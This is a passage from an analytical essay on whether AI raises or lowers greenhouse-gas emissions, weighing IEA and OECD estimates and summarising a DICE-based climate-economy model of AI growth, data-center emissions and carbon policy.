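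AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and machine-learning tools could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day in the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, by 2025. If all of that were oil, burning it would emit nearly 8 million tonnes a year, about as much as fifty of the 50-megawatt data centers. The net increase would be smaller, because extra oil lowers the price and leads some other producers to pump less. Stern and colleagues leave out AI's effects on polluting activities, so their total is closer to an estimate of AI's potential savings than of its net effect.

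At the UN climate talks in November 2026, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, objected to using future savings to justify pollution now. He said nobody can ask people to accept higher bills and more pollution "in exchange for promises of a better tomorrow" (eNCA, *UN climate chief warns of AI 'double-edged sword' at COP31*, 2026). Only ten countries had signed the AI pledge launched that day. The United States, China, the European Union, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had not.

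A tonne saved in 2035 makes up for most of the harm from a tonne emitted today, if the saving actually happens. Stiell's objection is strongest when the same saving is possible without the pollution. A company can run route-planning software in a wind-powered data center, so the fuel the software saves doesn't justify running it on gas.

### Growth and energy demand

AI could also raise emissions by making the world richer. The OECD modeled how AI would affect productivity, and the IEA used the results to estimate energy demand. World output would be 1.3 to 3.8 percent higher in 2035 than without AI's productivity gains, and energy demand 0.9 to 2.6 percent higher. The smaller increase in energy demand is about as much as the United Kingdom uses now, and the larger about as much as Japan uses. (The IEA's summary gives the rise in energy demand as 1 to 4 percent, which looks like the rounded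 range for output.)

Energy demand rises less than output because AI's gains are concentrated in office-based services and rich countries. Energy use per person in rich countries has fallen 15 percent since the mid-2000s, while income per person has risen by a quarter. In poorer countries, people tend to buy their first car or air conditioner as their incomes rise, so energy use follows income more closely.

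The IEA does not add up AI's effects because it is much more certain of some than others, but a rough sum helps show what the answer depends on. The table assumes that emissions from growth rise in proportion to energy demand, starting from about 35 billion tonnes a year.

| Effect on emissions in 2035 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Electricity for all data centers | +350 |
| Faster economic growth | +300 to +900 |
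| Existing AI tools, if widely used | −1,400 |
| Total if all the savings happen | −750 to −150 |
| Total if a quarter of the savings happen | +300 to +900 |

AI would lower emissions in 2035 only if companies achieved roughly 50 to 90 percent of the possible savings. This estimate somewhat overstates AI's emissions because it includes ordinary data centers and because growth in rich countries probably adds less carbon than the world average. But it also omits rebound effects and extra oil, which would add emissions. If adoption stays as low as it has been so far, AI is more likely to raise emissions than lower them over the next decade.

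### AI in a climate-economy model

Growth compounds, so its effect on emissions could be far larger by 2100. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to the 2023 version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model. In DICE, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, investment and cutting emissions to give people the most well-being over time. Emissions warm the planet, and warming destroys part of the output.

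Ye and colleagues give the planner something else to invest in, AI capital, which means data centers and their equipment. Workers use this capital to produce AI services, and the services speed up productivity growth:

productivity growth = growth without AI + θ × extra AI services ÷ A^β

θ (theta) measures how much the services help, and A is the present level of productivity. Because β is above zero, the same amount of AI adds less growth as the economy advances, since good ideas become harder to find. AI also automates tasks, which raises the share of income that goes to the owners of machines.

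AI affects the climate directly as well. The model calculates emissions as:

emissions = (1 − share saved by AI tools) × (carbon per dollar of ordinary capital × ordinary capital + carbon per dollar of AI capital × AI capital)

A dollar of AI capital causes more emissions than a dollar of ordinary capital. The planner can then pay to cut the total. AI also reduces the harm from warming, for example through better flood forecasts:

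damage = damage without AI × (0.58 + 0.42 × (AI capital at the start ÷ AI capital now)^0.17)

At 3°C of warming, the world would lose 3.12 percent of its output without help from AI and 1.81 percent if AI reached its full potential. Ye and colleagues assume that AI achieves half of this reduction by 2050, which implies that AI capital grows more than fiftyfold by then.

The starting figure for AI's emissions is 220 million tonnes a year, within published estimates of 38 to 330 million. The assumed saving from AI tools is 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between the estimates of the IEA and Stern and colleagues. That assumption is generous, given how slowly companies have adopted the tools.

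The model has two growth cases. In the modest case, which draws on forecasts by economists such as Acemoglu, AI raises growth about as much as earlier information technology did. In the transformative case, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth in 2100 is more than twice what it would be without AI. The table gives the results for weak climate policy, in which the carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and reaches only about $43 in 2100.

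| In 2100, with weak climate policy | No AI | Modest | Transformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in income per person | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Added by AI computing (billion tonnes) | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by faster growth (billion tonnes) | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Saved by AI tools (billion tonnes) | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Warming | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |

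AI adds about 0.1°C of warming in the modest case and 0.8°C in the transformative one. To cancel its own emissions, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per dollar of output by about 28 percent in the modest case and 90 percent in the transformative one.

To measure the harm from this warming, Ye and colleagues compared each result with a hypothetical world that has all of AI's growth but warms only as much as a world without AI. They expressed gains and losses as a permanent percentage change in consumption.

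| | Modest | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI before its climate cost | 7.6% | 87% |
| Climate cost with weak policy | 1.6% | 23% |
| Share of the gain lost with weak policy | 21% | 27% |
| Share lost with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Share lost with a 2°C limit on warming | 10.6% | 3.0% |

### What the model implies for a slowdown

Even with weak climate policy, AI leaves people better off in both cases. In the modest case, giving up AI would sacrifice 7.6 percent of consumption to avoid a 1.6 percent loss from the warming it causes. The best carbon tax would avoid 1.3 percentage points of that loss without giving up AI.

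The planner can also choose to have less AI, which is the closest the model comes to a slowdown. In the modest case, the planner would invest about 2.1 percent of world output in AI in 2050 and 3.7 percent in 2100 if warming did no damage. Counting climate damage with weak policy lowers those shares by 0.12 and 0.47 percentage points, or about 6 and 13 percent.

Climate policy largely reverses the cut in AI investment, which returns to almost 3.7 percent of output in 2100 under either the best carbon tax or a 2°C limit. Ye and colleagues explain that warming destroys part of what AI would help to produce, so AI is a better investment in a cooler world. Someone who wants as much AI as possible therefore has a reason to support a carbon tax.

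These results give little support to a pause now, because the model doesn't test a sudden halt. The reduction is small, grows over decades and applies to the whole world, while a moratorium stops nearly all new construction in one place for a year.

The case for a slowdown is stronger if AI transforms the economy and governments never seriously limit emissions. The best level of AI investment in 2100 is then 5.1 percent of output, compared with 12.7 percent under a 2°C limit. But governments that could agree to hold back AI worldwide for decades could probably agree to tax carbon, which would be much better. The best reply is that American politicians have so far found it easier to pass moratoriums than carbon taxes.

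### How far to trust the model

The model doesn't include power plants, so each dollar of AI capital causes the same emissions in a given year whether the data center runs on coal or hydropower. It therefore can't be used to test a rule requiring clean power for data centers, which may be the cheapest way to avoid much of their pollution.

Its estimates of emissions from AI computing are also very large. Even in the modest case, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes a year by 2100, 28 times what the IEA projects for all data centers in 2035. Emitting that much at today's average rate for data centers would take about 27,500 TWh of electricity, nearly as much as the whole world uses now. The 40.4 billion tonnes in the transformative case exceed all of today's emissions from burning fuel. Manufacturing accounts for some of these emissions, and demand for computing could multiply many times in the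 65 years after 2035. But emissions this high would also require people to become much richer and still rely on high-emission electricity.

The model also starts from a pessimistic baseline. Without AI, it projects 3.4°C of warming by 2100, while most projections of current policies are nearer 2.5 to 3°C. Damage rises faster than temperature, so the same added warming does more harm in a hotter world. In DICE, before any help from AI, the loss from adding 0.8°C is another 2.1 percent of output at 3.4°C, compared with 1.7 percent at 2.7°C.

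The model also treats humanity as one household, so the same people receive the gains from AI and bear the losses from climate change. A climate loss equal to a fifth of the gain therefore doesn't show whether a farmer in Bangladesh, who may gain little from AI, is better off.

The results depend most on the damage function, the formula used to calculate how much output is lost to warming. Ye and colleagues tried two alternative functions from a review of published damage estimates. The table shows how much of AI's gain is lost to climate costs.

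| Damage estimate | Modest, weak policy | Modest, best tax | Transformative, weak policy | Transformative, best tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2.5% | 25% | 1% |
| Main | 21% | 3.6% | 27% | 1.1% |
| High | 106% | 8% | 45% | 4% |

With the high estimate and weak policy, the climate costs of modest AI exceed its gain. The main estimate is fairly low, since in the modest case it puts the social cost of carbon at $61 in 2025, less than a third of the EPA's $210. Someone who trusts the EPA's figure should expect climate costs to cancel more than a fifth of the gain. The discount rate matters less. Across the rates that Ye and colleagues tried, climate costs canceled between 17 and 32 percent of modest AI's gain under weak policy.

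If governments set a carbon tax correctly, climate costs cancel only 8 percent of the gain in the modest case, even with the high damage estimate. The case for taxing emissions therefore depends much less on disputed numbers than the claim that AI is worth its climate cost without a tax does.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Energy savings are the easiest effect to measure. A company that sells building-control software could install it in half of its customers' buildings, chosen at random, and compare the meter readings a year later. Governments that subsidize AI for energy could require such trials. Cities with driverless taxis could report total miles driven, including those without passengers, and the change in bus and train ridership, to show how large the rebound is. Oil companies could disclose how much extra production they attribute to AI, as they sometimes do for investors.

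The effect of economic growth on emissions will take longer to see. If AI speeds up some economies by 2030, researchers can check whether their energy use and emissions rise, or whether richer households and companies spend the extra money on cleaner equipment.

Economists could improve the model sooner by adding a power sector in which data center operators choose between gas and clean electricity, and by separating rich countries from poor ones. They could also simulate a one-year halt in construction with carbon untaxed, using a range of damage estimates. This would test a pause more directly than any of the current results.
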